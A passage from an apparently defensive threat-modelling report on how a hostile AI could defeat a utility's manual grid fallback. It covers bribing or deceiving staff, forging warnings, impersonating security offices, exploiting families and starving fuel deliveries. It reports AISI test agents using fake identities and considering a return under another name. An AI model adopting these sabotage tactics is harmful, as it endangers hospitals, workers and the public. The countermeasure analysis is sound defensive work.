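The refusal is encouraging, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer also had no urgent reason to rush while reading the code. A dispatcher during a blackout would have only minutes to decide, and a refusal might leave a hospital without power. AISI's own staff took up to three days to notice the agents' activity, which began on 25 July.

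AI agents can also pay people to do things for them through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets agents advertise tasks and choose workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no labour or contract law was written for an employer that is not legally a person. Semafor reports that the site has had more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid somebody to bring more beer when supplies ran low.

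Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of the 303 RentAHuman advertisements they examined came through software interfaces of the kind agents use. They also identified six types of abuse, including impersonation and fraud with login credentials. People can use these interfaces too, so their use alone doesn't prove that an AI decided to place an advertisement. There may also be less paid work on the site than the number of advertisements suggests. A reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

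An AI can already hire a stranger for an errand. These reports contain no case of an AI hiring anyone to damage a utility, and a person willing to deliver beer might well refuse to wreck a transformer. A harmful task that looks like an errand is the greater worry. RUSI counts photographing infrastructure as sabotage when it serves a hostile plan, and the photographer may not know about the plan.

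### The chance of an acceptance before a report

Suppose an AI approaches the staff of one site, one after another. Each person accepts with chance *a*, reports the approach with chance *r*, or ignores it. One report ends the attempt. Let *P* be the chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports. Either the first person accepts, or the first person ignores the approach and the AI is back where it started, so

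*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*P*

which gives

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If the attack needs two people and they decide independently, the chance is *P*². The percentages below are invented.

| Type of request | Accept | Report | One acceptance needed | Two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bribe | 1% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Looks innocent, few agree | 1% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Looks innocent, half agree | 50% | 1% | 98% | 96% |

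The result depends only on the ratio of acceptances to reports, not on how many people ignore the approach. Doubling the reporting rate therefore helps as much as halving the acceptance rate, and either would cut the 5 percent to 2.4 percent.

Innocent-looking requests are far more dangerous because hardly anyone reports them. The middle row understates the danger, since people would presumably agree to an ordinary-looking request much more often than to a bribe.

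Even a small chance of success at each site can make at least one success likely across a country. If 100 independent sites each face the 5 percent case and don't share reports, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^100, or about 99 percent. Disabling manual fallbacks nationwide would take more than one success, however. The AI should expect about five among the 100 sites, and the chance of ten or more is only about 2 percent. Requiring two acceptances at each site cuts the chance of any success to about 20 percent.

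### Where the estimate fails

The assumption that approaches come one at a time is the easiest for an AI to break. It could contact all 120 of the example utility's switching staff in the same minute. With the bribe figures, the company would get about 24 reports, but there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one person accepted. By the time the first report arrived, it would be too late to stop anyone from accepting, but the company could still prevent the damage, for instance by ordering that nobody enter a substation alone until further notice.

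Staff also differ, and an AI that has studied them would start with whoever seems most likely to agree. If a heavily indebted employee had a 20 percent chance of accepting and a 5 percent chance of reporting the offer, the formula would give 80 percent for employees like that one, however loyal the rest of the staff were.

A report helps only if somebody acts on it. If half of all reports went unread, the effective reporting rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent, and the chance of an acceptance would rise from 5 to 9 percent. Even after a report is acted on, an AI can come back under another name, as the agent in AISI's exercise considered doing. If it could make 14 fresh attempts at the same site, each with a 5 percent chance of acceptance, its chance of at least one acceptance would be about even. The true figure may be lower, since staff who had just dealt with one attempt would presumably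 report the next more readily.

An acceptance may not be genuine, which works in the defender's favour. Tidy kept talking to the criminals after he had told his editor, and the FBI monitored Kriuchkov's discussions. Other recruits will take the money and do nothing, or bungle the job. According to OCCRP, Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and that the authorities can usually round them up. An AI would have to recruit extra people to allow for this.

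### Requiring two people for one action

Under a two-person rule, two qualified people must each check a critical action before anyone carries it out, and either can refuse. Vermeer and Heitzenrater proposed something similar in a RAND paper on safeguards. In the bribe case, the rule cuts the chance that the bribe succeeds from 5 to 0.2 percent, provided the two people decide independently.

Employees may not decide independently. ICCT found that about 90 percent of the perpetrators in its data acted with at least one other person, and that friends played a crucial part in recruiting young perpetrators. The recruiter who spoke to the invented surveyor was disappointed that the surveyor was alone. If the first employee to accept then asks a regular work partner, who agrees 30 percent of the time and otherwise reports the request, the chance of getting both is 1.4 percent, about six times as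 high as if the two decided independently.

A company can make collusion harder by drawing partners by lot at the start of each shift. If an AI approached all 120 switching staff at once and each had a 1 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least two would agree is about 34 percent. But the chance that any of the 60 random pairs would contain two people who had both agreed is only 0.6 percent. The draw has to be done on paper, because an AI that controlled the rota could put its two recruits together.

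Deceiving both members of a crew with the same forged order gets around the two-person rule more completely, because the second person's check then adds nothing. The two therefore need different evidence. One could confirm the order with the control room using a printed code, while the other reads the panel meters and makes sure nobody is working on the line. If either check fails, they leave the breaker alone and report it.

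The two approvers also have to be real people. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that specialists responded to AISI's incident by warning against approval processes that depend on a single person's judgement. But the agent had invented several identities, so software that merely counts approvals from two accounts could count one AI twice. For switching in the field, the simplest safeguard is for both people to stand at the equipment and know each other by sight.

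A two-person rule does not prevent obstruction. During a manual restoration, one bribed or frightened employee can delay the work by refusing to agree or failing to turn up, and requiring two people doubles the number who can do this. A reserve who can replace either partner limits the delay, and a company should be suspicious if the same person keeps finding reasons to stop.

### Vetting staff and contractors

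Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access, and ideally again from time to time. It can lower the acceptance rate, but probably less than companies hope. Of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data, 44 had a criminal record, so a check for convictions would have missed the other 128. But most of them were not applying for jobs at a utility, where checks can also look for things like debts or false references.

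The Tesla employee who reported the plot was a Russian immigrant whom a Russian acquaintance had singled out. Vetting that treated nationality as a warning sign could have excluded the person who stopped the attack. It might also make other employees from the same background less willing to report similar plots.

Somebody who passed a background check five years ago may since have run up debts or been blackmailed. Collusion weakens vetting when an employee the adversary has already recruited vouches for a friend or works in the office that carries out the checks. Vetting does almost nothing to prevent deception, because an honest employee can follow a false instruction as readily as anybody else. Temporary staff hired during a crisis would get the least thorough checks, just when the company most needed those staff.

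### Reporting channels and shared warnings

Reporting worked in the Tesla case because the employee knew whom to tell and the company acted quickly. At the end of 2024, Ukraine gave its whole population an easy way to report recruitment attempts by setting up a chatbot. It had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, and the SSU later counted more than 10,000. These totals show that many people will report an attempt if it takes only a few clicks, but they don't give a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many people were approached and said nothing.

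RUSI recommends rewards for reporting recruitment attempts. A utility could offer them too, though large rewards might also attract invented reports. Thanking staff who raise false alarms costs less and encourages reporting, because an employee who was mocked for a false alarm will keep quiet about the next suspicious approach. Asking staff to report odd but innocent requests, such as a stranger's interest in their shift times, would help with the cases that are most dangerous according to the arithmetic.

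A recruited insider who receives the reports could delete them. An AI could also impersonate the security office, as Russian operatives impersonated Ukrainian officers, and tell an employee that the matter is being handled and must stay secret. Both tricks are harder if staff have two separate reporting channels, one of them a named person they can visit.

Shared warnings matter most once many companies are under attack. In the bribe case, the result for 100 sites depends heavily on who hears about the first report.

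| Who receives a report | Chance of at least one success | If two acceptances are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the site concerned | 99% | 20% |
| A group of 10 sites | 39% | At most 2% |
| All 100 sites | 5% | At most 0.2% |

The figures for sharing are optimistic because they depend on warnings arriving at once and stopping every later approach from succeeding. RUSI found that police, intelligence agencies and private companies often fail to share what they know about sabotage, and that investigations move more slowly than the payments. If an AI approached every site on the same morning, a warning that took a day would arrive too late to stop staff from accepting, but it might still arrive before the recruits acted.

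General warnings avoid this delay because they go out in advance. Grey Dynamics' *Russia's "Disposable" Agents* mentions a campaign that Germany launched in September 2025 with the slogan "Don't Become a Disposable Agent". RUSI suggests telling potential recruits that their handlers may not pay them and will not protect them. A utility could add that an employer or official met only on a screen may be an AI. That will not dissuade everyone, but it gives people a reason to ask to meet in person before they agree to anything.

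An AI could also use a warning system to deceive every company at once. A forged alert naming honest staff as traitors could lead 100 companies to send experienced people home. Companies should therefore confirm a warning by a separate route before suspending anyone. Meanwhile, they can take precautions that do little harm if the warning is false, such as changing which staff are paired and putting a supervisor at the gate.

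## Keeping control rooms and field sites staffed

Even if a company keeps bribed and deceived people away from its breakers, it still needs enough reliable staff to operate them. Manual operation takes many more people than remote control, and the crisis that makes it necessary also gives staff reasons to stay home.

### How many substations 120 people can cover

The example utility's 60 substations normally have nobody on site. Keeping one person at each around the clock would take 60 × 168 = 10,080 hours a week, or 240 people working 42 hours each. The company has only 120 people qualified to switch equipment. They could cover every site by working 84 hours a week each, which means 12 hours a day with no days off. Every two people who stayed home would then leave a site uncovered, so with a quarter of the staff absent, the remaining 90 could cover 45 sites.

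People working alone can't follow a two-person rule either. Pairs and normal hours reduce the coverage much further.

| Substations covered around the clock | 120 staff available | 90 staff available |
|---|---|---|
| One person per site, 84-hour week | 60 | 45 |
| One person per site, 42-hour week | 30 | 22 |
| Two people per site, 84-hour week | 30 | 22 |
| Two people per site, 42-hour week | 15 | 11 |

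These figures assume that the control room and the repair crews take none of the 120.

The company therefore has to choose which sites to staff permanently. It could keep one pair at each of the 10 substations that matter most to hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges, and send the other five pairs round the remaining 50, provided they have fuel for their vehicles. If each visit takes an hour including the drive, each of those 50 sites gets a visit about every 10 hours. With a quarter of the staff absent, only one pair is left to travel, and visits are 50 hours apart. Cutting the permanently staffed sites to eight frees two more pairs and shortens the interval to about 17 hours, but a fault at an unstaffed site could still go unnoticed for most of a day.

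### Living at work during COVID-19

The best evidence on keeping a control room staffed through a long emergency comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which balances supply and demand on New York State's grid, asked for volunteers to live at work to avoid infection, a practice the industry calls sequestration. According to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 31 operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers moved in on 23 March after testing negative, and the sequestration lasted eight weeks.

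The volunteers worked 12-hour shifts, the day crew at one control centre and the night crew at another about 15 miles away. They slept in camping trailers, one or two to a trailer. They ate frozen pies for the first few days, until the caterers could provide fresh meals. Families could visit on Thursdays if they stayed outside the gate.

NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020) says that seven operators worked each shift, which makes 98 individual 12-hour shifts a week. If shared equally among 31 operators, that is about 38 hours each. NYISO's experience is therefore good evidence that people can live at a control centre for two months, but not that they can work 84-hour weeks. About half the operators had served in the Navy and were used to long absences from home. Demand was also unusually low, which made some days lighter, and the computers worked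 throughout.

Other companies made similar arrangements, several of which the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, described in 2020.

| Organisation | Who lived on site | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New York Power Authority | 82 plant and transmission operators | Two 12-hour shifts a day |
| Tallahassee, Florida | About half of a team of 44 | Weekly swap with the half at home |
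| SMUD, California | Grid operators and energy traders | 10-day stints |
| Colorado Springs Utilities | One of two power plant crews | Weekly swap |

The longest stays were at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) reports that PJM sequestered a group of dispatchers for 11 weeks in 2020, and sequestered operators again from December 2020 to March 2021. S&P Global (2020) had reported a plan for 21 days, though that may have been the length of one crew's stay. PJM also turned its training simulator into a third control room so that it would still have a full healthy shift if the virus spread. Grid operators in Australia, India and Brazil kept their control rooms running without sequestering staff. They separated crews or control rooms and limited access.

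The weekly swap in Tallahassee would suit the example utility. If the two halves of its 120 staff took turns working 12-hour shifts for seven days, each person would average 42 hours a week. The company could still keep 15 pairs on duty at a time, and staff who lived on site during their working week would travel from home and back once a fortnight instead of seven times.

### What carries over to an AI attack

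ESCC, the council through which US electricity companies coordinate with the federal government, collected the industry's pandemic practices in *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. The guide recommends that each sequestered shift last at least 14 days and reports that the longest stay in practice at the time was six weeks, because housing and feeding people is expensive and every crew change risks infection. It also recommends isolating a complete reserve shift and not using its members to fill single gaps elsewhere.

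Several companies decided to sequester staff once the number available fell to 50 percent above their minimum. If the example utility needed at least 60 people, it would begin sequestering when only 90 were available, with a quarter of its staff missing. The guide warns that companies can also start too early and then struggle to continue for as long as necessary.

Some of the methods that worked against a virus would not help against an AI. ESCC suggested postponing switching to lighten the operators' workload, but switching is much of what operators do during manual operation. It also suggested having support staff work from home. NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021) describes better home working as the main lesson that companies could apply to other emergencies, but a company that has isolated its operational technology has deliberately cut the connections that remote staff would use.

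Contact with families is harder to replace. NYISO's operators kept in touch by phone, text and video. An AI could block or imitate all three, but the Thursday visits at the gate would still work.

NERC also found that companies had to adjust their plans once they put them into practice, and warned that a pandemic could contaminate both the main control centre and its backup. NYISO had considered that possibility, and its last resort was to have two local utilities, Consolidated Edison and National Grid, help run the grid (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2020). An AI that had compromised both of NYISO's control rooms might have reached those utilities too.

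### Intentions and attendance

Sequestration began with volunteers, and a company can't be sure how many it would get. Researchers have often asked essential workers whether they would come to work in a serious pandemic. *Less Than Half of Essential Workers Are Willing to Report to Work*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, reports a survey of hospital, police, fire, ambulance, public health and prison staff. Eighty percent said they would be able to come and 65 percent said they would be willing, but fewer than half said both.

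Other surveys found more willingness, especially when attendance was compulsory. *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees' willingness to report to work* found that about 20 percent of municipal staff would not or would rather not come to work if their employer only asked, and about 11 percent if it required them to. *Characterizing hospital workers' willingness to report to duty in an influenza pandemic* reported equivalent figures of 28 and 18 percent at a large city hospital. These differences are a reason to agree with staff in advance which emergency duties are compulsory.

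Applied to the example utility's 120 staff, these surveys give a range of 13 to more than 60 absentees. More surveys might not narrow it. Aoyagi, Beck and colleagues (2015), in *Healthcare workers' willingness to work during an influenza pandemic*, reviewed 43 studies and gave up calculating an average because the results varied too much. All of these results are also answers to a hypothetical question.

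Records of what people did are more encouraging. In *Reporting for Duty?*, Trainor and Barsky (2011) reviewed 180 documents to examine whether emergency responders desert their posts in disasters. According to the University of Delaware (2011), they found that responders often feel torn between work and family but are unlikely to abandon their jobs if their employers take steps to protect them.

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 fits that pattern. Some New Orleans police officers abandoned their posts, while the city's fire and ambulance services reported no such cases. *Emergency Management Information System Support Rectifying First Responder Role Abandonment* points out that the police department already had problems with leadership and with keeping staff, which the hurricane made worse. One city's experience doesn't prove that good management keeps people at work, but a company that already loses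 staff because of its managers should expect to lose more in a crisis.

The largest attendance record comes from *Impact of COVID-19 on the mental health of public university hospital workers*, which followed 32,691 hospital workers in Brazil. Absence for reasons other than COVID-19 and mental illness fell by 26.6 percent compared with the period before the pandemic, while the odds of absence for mental illness rose by 39 percent. Total absence may still have risen, because the first figure excludes workers who were off with the virus. Absence from all causes rose at the onset and declined only later. This matters because a utility switching to manual operation would need people most in the first days.

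None of these groups worked for an electricity company, so the example utility's assumption that a quarter of staff would be absent is no more than a reasonable planning figure. A careful plan would also say what the company would do if half were absent.

### The shift that could not go home

Russian forces seized the Chornobyl nuclear site in Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the staff on duty had to stay. They had been at their workplaces for about 600 hours when the first of them left on 20 March, according to World Nuclear News' *First Chernobyl staff rotate, after 25 days*. That total includes any time they slept. Rappler reported shortly afterwards that the site held 211 technical staff and guards.

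The Chornobyl shift showed impressive endurance, holding out slightly longer than the 23 days that the fallback must last if the AI is running in one company's data centres. But Chornobyl no longer generates electricity, and its staff were looking after radioactive waste, not restoring a regional grid by hand.

The effect of fatigue is harder to judge. The Chernobyl plant said its staff had maintained an appropriate level of safety. According to Astro Awani's *Chernobyl staff rotated out for first time since site's capture*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had warned that the staff were exhausted and that their exhaustion was a growing threat to safety. It said they had worked "without proper rest" and in the presence of foreign soldiers. Neither statement gives a count of mistakes. A utility should take the warning seriously, because a tired crew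 can kill a colleague by closing the wrong breaker.

Most of the first shift could not have left, so their staying is weak evidence of loyalty. The people who had a choice provide better evidence. IAEA's *Update 28* (2022) reports that 46 staff volunteered to enter the occupied site to relieve their colleagues, and that 13 of the original technical staff declined to leave. Their reasons are unknown, and may have included fear of the journey as well as duty.

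The relief crew then got stuck as well. The weak point was the road between the plant and the staff's homes. Reuters' *Chernobyl staff have not been rotated in four days* (2022) reported that fighting had reached the town where many of the staff lived, and Ukraine could not say when the next change would happen. The Russians withdrew on 31 March, but even then the only route was by river. World Nuclear News' *Second staff rotation at Chernobyl* describes how a boat took 49 people in and 51 out in April. Thirteen workers had by then been on site for more than six weeks.

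### What an adversary could disturb without touching the plant

An AI could wear down a manual fallback by disrupting the lives of the people who operate it, without having to recruit anyone. If the example utility's staff were working 84-hour weeks, keeping 30 of them at home would leave 15 substations unstaffed, just as if the crews had walked away.

Pay is an obvious target, since wages depend on computers at the company and at the banks. Most people would probably work through one missed payday, but fewer would work through three with rent due. A company can reduce the risk by arranging for its bank to repeat the last normal wage payments automatically if the payroll system fails, and by keeping some cash for staff in hardship. The bank arrangement would not help if the bank's systems were down.

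Staff may be unable to get to work even when there is no fighting. Trains may stop, police may close roads, and the night crew may receive a false message that a road is closed or their shift has been cancelled. Crews can verify rota changes with the same printed codes they use for switching orders. For staff who live far away, beds at the depot are more reliable than any transport arrangement.

Staff will also leave if they think their families are in danger, whether or not the danger is real. Medical Xpress (2010) describes research on essential workers in which healthy people expected to stay home to look after children or sick relatives. Robyn Gershon, one of the researchers, said that making sure workers can talk to their families while on duty can have a big effect on their ability and willingness to work. An AI could exploit this by cutting telephone lines or calling an employee in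 the voice of a frightened child.

Trust in managers may matter most, because staff who trust their managers are more likely to check an alarming message before acting on it. An AI could forge messages suggesting that managers had moved their own families to safety or were hiding the risks of the work. Human attackers have already exploited staff anxiety in an emergency. A PJM director wrote for IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, that PJM had seen more phishing emails with COVID-19 in the subject line. Regular face-to-face briefings, in which managers also admit bad news, would make such forgeries less believable.

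Workers have kept critical sites staffed in past crises, which counts against the most pessimistic view. Chornobyl's relief crew volunteered to enter a site held by an invading army, and NYISO's operators left home without knowing for how long. But both groups knew what the danger was, while staff facing an AI might not know whether they were under attack or which of their managers' messages were genuine.

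### Finding more people

The example utility, for which all the assumptions are invented, can estimate how much each preparation would add. It starts with 90 available staff working 42-hour weeks, enough to keep about 11 pairs on duty at any time.

| Preparation | Assumption | Extra pairs on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Retired staff | 20 people work 21 hours a week | 1.25 |
| Family support | 12 of the 30 absentees come back | 1.5 |
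| Mutual aid | 24 people come from other companies | 3 |
| Longer hours | The 90 work 60 hours instead of 42 | 4.8 |

The first three together would raise the number from 11 to 17. Adding the 60-hour week, including for the 12 who came back, would raise it to about 22. Even then, more than half the substations would have nobody on site at any moment.

Retired staff add little to headcount, but some may have switched equipment by hand before the company automated it. PJM trained recent retirees and former control-room staff as a reserve, using online courses and its simulator. PJM's director cautioned in the IEEE-USA article that experience gives people "tribal knowledge" that training does not easily pass on. ESCC would have such people mainly monitor the system and leave operating it to certified staff, except in extreme circumstances.

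Family support is probably the cheapest of the four. ESCC lists childcare, transport, medical needs and groceries, and advises sequestering a few more people than the work requires so that someone can leave for an emergency at home. The company could ask each employee now what would keep them at home and arrange help with the most common problems.

Companies routinely lend one another staff after storms, a practice called mutual aid. During the pandemic the New York Power Authority signed one agreement to share trained people and supplies with National Grid and the state's independent power producers, and another with Ontario Power Generation in Canada. Field crews are easier to lend than control-room operators, who would have to learn another company's layout, vocabulary, procedures and heavily customised software. During manual operation the software matters less, but the layout, vocabulary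 and procedures matter at least as much.

An AI attack could also leave a utility without mutual aid when it most needs it. After a storm, distant companies have crews to spare, but an AI could attack them all in the same week. The example utility should therefore count on 14 pairs from the first three measures, not 17, unless its partners have promised people they can spare even while running their own systems by hand. Mutual aid also brings strangers to substations where safety depends on people knowing each other by sight. The companies should exchange photographs on paper beforehand, and each visitor should work with a local partner.

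Longer hours add the most staff time, and a company can introduce them overnight, but they are the only measure on the list that exhausts existing staff. A 60-hour week may be acceptable for two weeks while retired staff and borrowed crews arrive, but a company planning for three months should assume close to normal hours. It should also set the limit in advance and have someone other than the shift supervisor enforce it, because supervisors who are short of people tend to justify one more shift.

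New recruits would come too late to help in most of the cases considered so far. Jon Sawyer, who managed NYISO's control room, told Greentech Media that an operator needs months of training on the software alone. ESCC noted that power station specialists have years of experience with their own plant and that companies can't train replacements quickly. Someone hired on the first day of a 23-day emergency would probably contribute nothing as an operator, and someone hired at the start of a 90-day emergency might contribute for a few weeks at the end.

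People can learn a narrower job much faster. Office staff or meter readers could probably learn within days to read a substation's panel, recognise a few danger signs and report them with a printed code. They could not switch anything, but they would give the control room readings that don't depend on its computers. Qualified pairs could then travel to the sites that needed them instead of waiting at quiet ones.

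## Keeping backup generators supplied with fuel

Crews need fuel to drive between substations, and wherever the power is off, substations, telephone exchanges, waterworks and hospitals need diesel for their backup generators. A generator burns fuel only while it runs, so the example utility's 96 hours of diesel would last much longer at any site that crews reconnected. At sites they can't reconnect, a tank sized for a storm might have to last for weeks or months.

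### From the refinery to the engine

*Liquid Fuels*, a chapter of New York City's review of Hurricane Sandy, describes how fuel reaches the city. Refineries near New York and Philadelphia supply 35 to 40 percent of it, pipelines from the Gulf Coast supply a similar share, and ships bring the rest. The fuel goes to terminals, groups of large storage tanks mostly on the waterfront, and trucks carry it from there to filling stations and buildings. The table shows what each stage needs, including the communications and staff that fuel companies typically rely on.

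| Stage | Electricity | Communications and payment | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery | A large supply from the grid | Production schedules, sales | Plant operators |
| Pipeline | Pumping stations | Remote control, billing | Controllers |
| Terminal | Pumps and truck-loading equipment | Customer accounts, permission to load | Loading staff |
| Tanker truck | None while driving | Order, address, route | Driver |
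| Site tank | Often a pump to lift fuel to the engine | Level reading, reordering | Someone to let the driver in |
| Engine | A charged starter battery | Sometimes a remote start signal | Operator, mechanic |

Diesel reaches backup generators through equipment that needs grid power. A refinery that loses power for more than a few hours shuts down and takes weeks to restart, and the city found that terminals and filling stations generally had no generators. Fuel can also stop flowing while every pump works, as may have happened in 2021 if Colonial Pipeline shut down because it could not bill its customers.

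### How long the tanks last

Most generator tanks are small because their owners expect a truck to refill them. US military bases typically store enough diesel to run their generators for two to seven days (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, US National Renewable Energy Laboratory [NREL], 2020). The US Army, Navy and Air Force now require one to two weeks of backup power (NREL, *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*, 2020), which means many bases need fuel deliveries to meet that requirement.

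| Who holds the fuel | Reserve |
|---|---|
| US military bases | 2 to 7 days of generator use |
| New York City government | Almost 2 weeks of its own normal use, if the tanks are full |
| New York City filling stations | About 4 days of demand, if the tanks are full |
| Example utility (invented) | 4 days of generator use |

A rule that requires backup power may include little about fuel. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have emergency power in places such as operating theatres and intensive care units, but a hospital with a good generator can still run out of diesel within days. The example utility should list each hospital, waterworks and telephone exchange that it depends on, and ask how many hours each one's tank would last at the load its generator would really carry and how full the tank usually is.

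Deliveries extend the reserve according to a simple formula. If a tank holds *S* hours of fuel at full load, the site uses a fraction *u* of its full-load consumption, and deliveries replace a fraction *d*, the tank runs dry after

*T* = *S* / (*u* − *d*)

provided that *u* is larger than *d*. At full load, the example utility would need deliveries to cover 83 percent of its consumption to last the 23 days required if the AI is running in one company's data centres, and 96 percent to last 90 days. Without any deliveries, 90 days would take more than 22 times its present storage.

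### What happened after Hurricane Sandy

Sandy came ashore in New Jersey on 29 October 2012 and disrupted nearly every stage of this chain. All 39 fuel terminals in the New York metropolitan area were out of service for three days, and only 79 percent were working ten days after the storm. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) reports that diesel deliveries from New York Harbor terminals were still at 55 percent of their earlier level in the week of 7 to 13 November. Two New Jersey refineries stayed shut for more than three weeks.

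At that level of deliveries, the example utility's tanks would last about nine days. They could run out sooner, because the 55 percent is a share of ordinary demand, and a long blackout adds demand from thousands of generators that normally burn almost no fuel.

The region did not run out of diesel. Stocks of diesel and heating oil in the Northeast fell by only about 10 percent in the weeks after the storm. Some of that fuel was heating oil or was stored far from New York, but the drop was small enough that much of the problem was probably getting fuel out of the tanks and to the people who needed it.

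Contracts made this harder because most of the city's filling stations could buy only from designated suppliers, even when those suppliers' terminals were shut. Stations owned by the oil company Hess received fuel from its terminals outside the region and stayed open about twice as long each day as the others.

People disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Hospitals told US investigators that petrol was often available but that stations had no power to pump it. The City of New York concluded that most of its stations had power, since 90 percent of them were outside the areas with widespread outages, but had no fuel. Both accounts may be right, because the hospitals were spread over three states and some areas lost far more power than the city did. In WAMC's *Fuel Supply System Fixes Pick Up Gas After Superstorm Sandy* (2013), oil analyst Tom Kloza said that panic buying caused most of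 the problem.

Some hospitals that lost grid power also had trouble with their backup generators. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Emergency Preparedness and Response During Superstorm Sandy* (2014) surveyed hospitals in the disaster areas, and 172 replied. Grid power failed at 69 of them, and backup generators were unreliable at 28 of those. Fuel shortages substantially affected patient care at 29 hospitals. One hospital had its generators on the 13th floor but its fuel pumps in the basement, which flooded. Staff passed fuel up the stairs by hand until they could evacuate the patients.

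Several improvised measures worked. Colonial Pipeline brought portable generators to its flooded site at Linden, New Jersey, and restored normal flow after about five days. The owner of a terminal at Inwood, on Long Island, told Newsday that it was working two days after the storm because its tanks stood above the flood and it got generators quickly. In Brooklyn, the city and federal agencies opened an emergency filling station that supplied 450,000 gallons to more than 25,000 vehicles, including ambulances and utility trucks.

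The city didn't start rationing fuel until the eleventh day after the storm, when it limited drivers to buying on alternate days according to their number plates. Kloza thought rationing should have started sooner because it calmed the panic. The share of stations with fuel rose afterwards, but supply was recovering at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement rationing caused.

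### Sixteen hours without power in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. ENTSO-E's final report (2026) attributes it to a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

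That result is reassuring for the grid, but it is weak evidence about fuel supply, because the example utility's tanks would last six times as long as Spain's restoration took, even without a delivery. A 16-hour blackout mainly tests whether generators start and whether anyone has maintained them. Some outages last much longer. Hurricane Maria left parts of Puerto Rico without grid power for months in 2017 and 2018.

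### How long a generator keeps running

Even with unlimited fuel, engines break down. Marqusee and colleagues estimate the chance *R* that a generator is still working after *t* hours as

*R*(*t*) = *A*(1 − *F*)*e*^(−*t*/*M*)

where *A* is the chance that the generator is not already under repair when the power fails, *F* is the chance that it fails to start, and *M* is the mean running time before a failure. For well-maintained machines, they put *A* at 99.98 percent, *F* at 0.13 percent and *M* at 1,662 hours, based on maintenance records for 239 generators. The last term therefore decides almost everything in a long outage. For a sample of 147 badly maintained generators in Hong Kong, *M* was only 61 hours.

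The next table applies the formula to the relevant durations. With two generators, the site loses power only if both fail, so the chance that it keeps power is 2*R* − *R*².

| Running time | One generator, well maintained | One generator, poorly maintained | Two well maintained, no repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 99% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 96 hours | 94% | 20% | 99.7% |
| 14 days | 82% | Under 1% | 97% |
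| 23 days | 72% | Under 1% | 92% |
| 90 days | 27% | Under 1% | 47% |

Marqusee and colleagues modelled outages of up to two weeks, so the figures for longer outages are extrapolations. They assume that a generator is no more likely to fail in its third month than on its first day, and that it never has to stop for maintenance. Even if both assumptions hold, uncertainty about *M* gives a range of 16 to 41 percent for one generator over 90 days.

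If each of the example utility's 60 substations has one well-maintained generator, three or four will probably have failed by the time the first tanks run dry. If fuel deliveries continue, about 17 will have failed after 23 days and 44 after 90. Maintenance is probably the cheapest way to reduce these failures. In a US Army survey of more than 200 sites, 17 percent of sites had no maintenance schedule or did not follow the one they had.

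Repair makes a large difference. The average repair in the Army's data took 37 hours, including the wait for parts and technicians. At that speed, a site with one generator would expect about 1.3 breakdowns in 90 days and roughly two days without power. For a site with two generators running together, the mean time until both are broken at once is

(*M*/2)(3 + *M*/*r*)

where *r* is the average repair time in hours. With *r* at 37 hours, this is about four and a half years, and the chance of getting through 90 days without losing power is 95 percent, about twice as high as without repairs. If repairs take ten days on average, it falls to 78 percent.

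Marqusee and colleagues assume no repairs, because parts and staff are hard to get in a widespread outage. An AI that disrupted ordering and delivery would make parts even harder to get, so the example utility should keep the parts that fail most often at its own depot. Buying the same model of generator for many sites would let the utility move parts between them, though a shared design fault could then stop many machines.

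Connecting generators in a microgrid, a local power network, also helps a site survive breakdowns, because the remaining machines can share the load. In the NREL model, a microgrid with one spare generator had to cut at most 3.4 percent of a base's critical load after two weeks, whereas with one generator per building, 13 to 25 percent of the buildings had no power. But a microgrid, unlike a stand-alone generator, depends on a communications network, which an AI might attack. Against this adversary, two stand-alone generators at each vital site may be the better choice, even though the model's results favour the microgrid.

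### Starving many sites at once

An AI could cause a shortage without destroying any fuel. The example utility has 60 sites, each storing four days of diesel, so it needs an average of 15 full deliveries a day. If false orders wasted one trip in five and the same 12 sites always missed out, those sites would run dry after four days, even though the company was still receiving 80 percent of its fuel. If the company spread the loss evenly, all 60 would keep running for 20 days. Altered priorities can therefore do more damage than a modest cut in supply, because they can concentrate the shortage at the hospitals or control rooms that matter most.

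Blocking a few terminals could have a similar effect. When the Linden site lost power in 2012, Colonial shut the part of its pipeline that served Philadelphia, New Jersey and New York Harbor. According to RTÉ, many terminals in Linden had no power until 11 November, nearly two weeks after the storm. If one terminal refills all 60 of a company's site tanks, losing that terminal is a common-cause failure, though the company may count the full tanks as 60 independent reserves.

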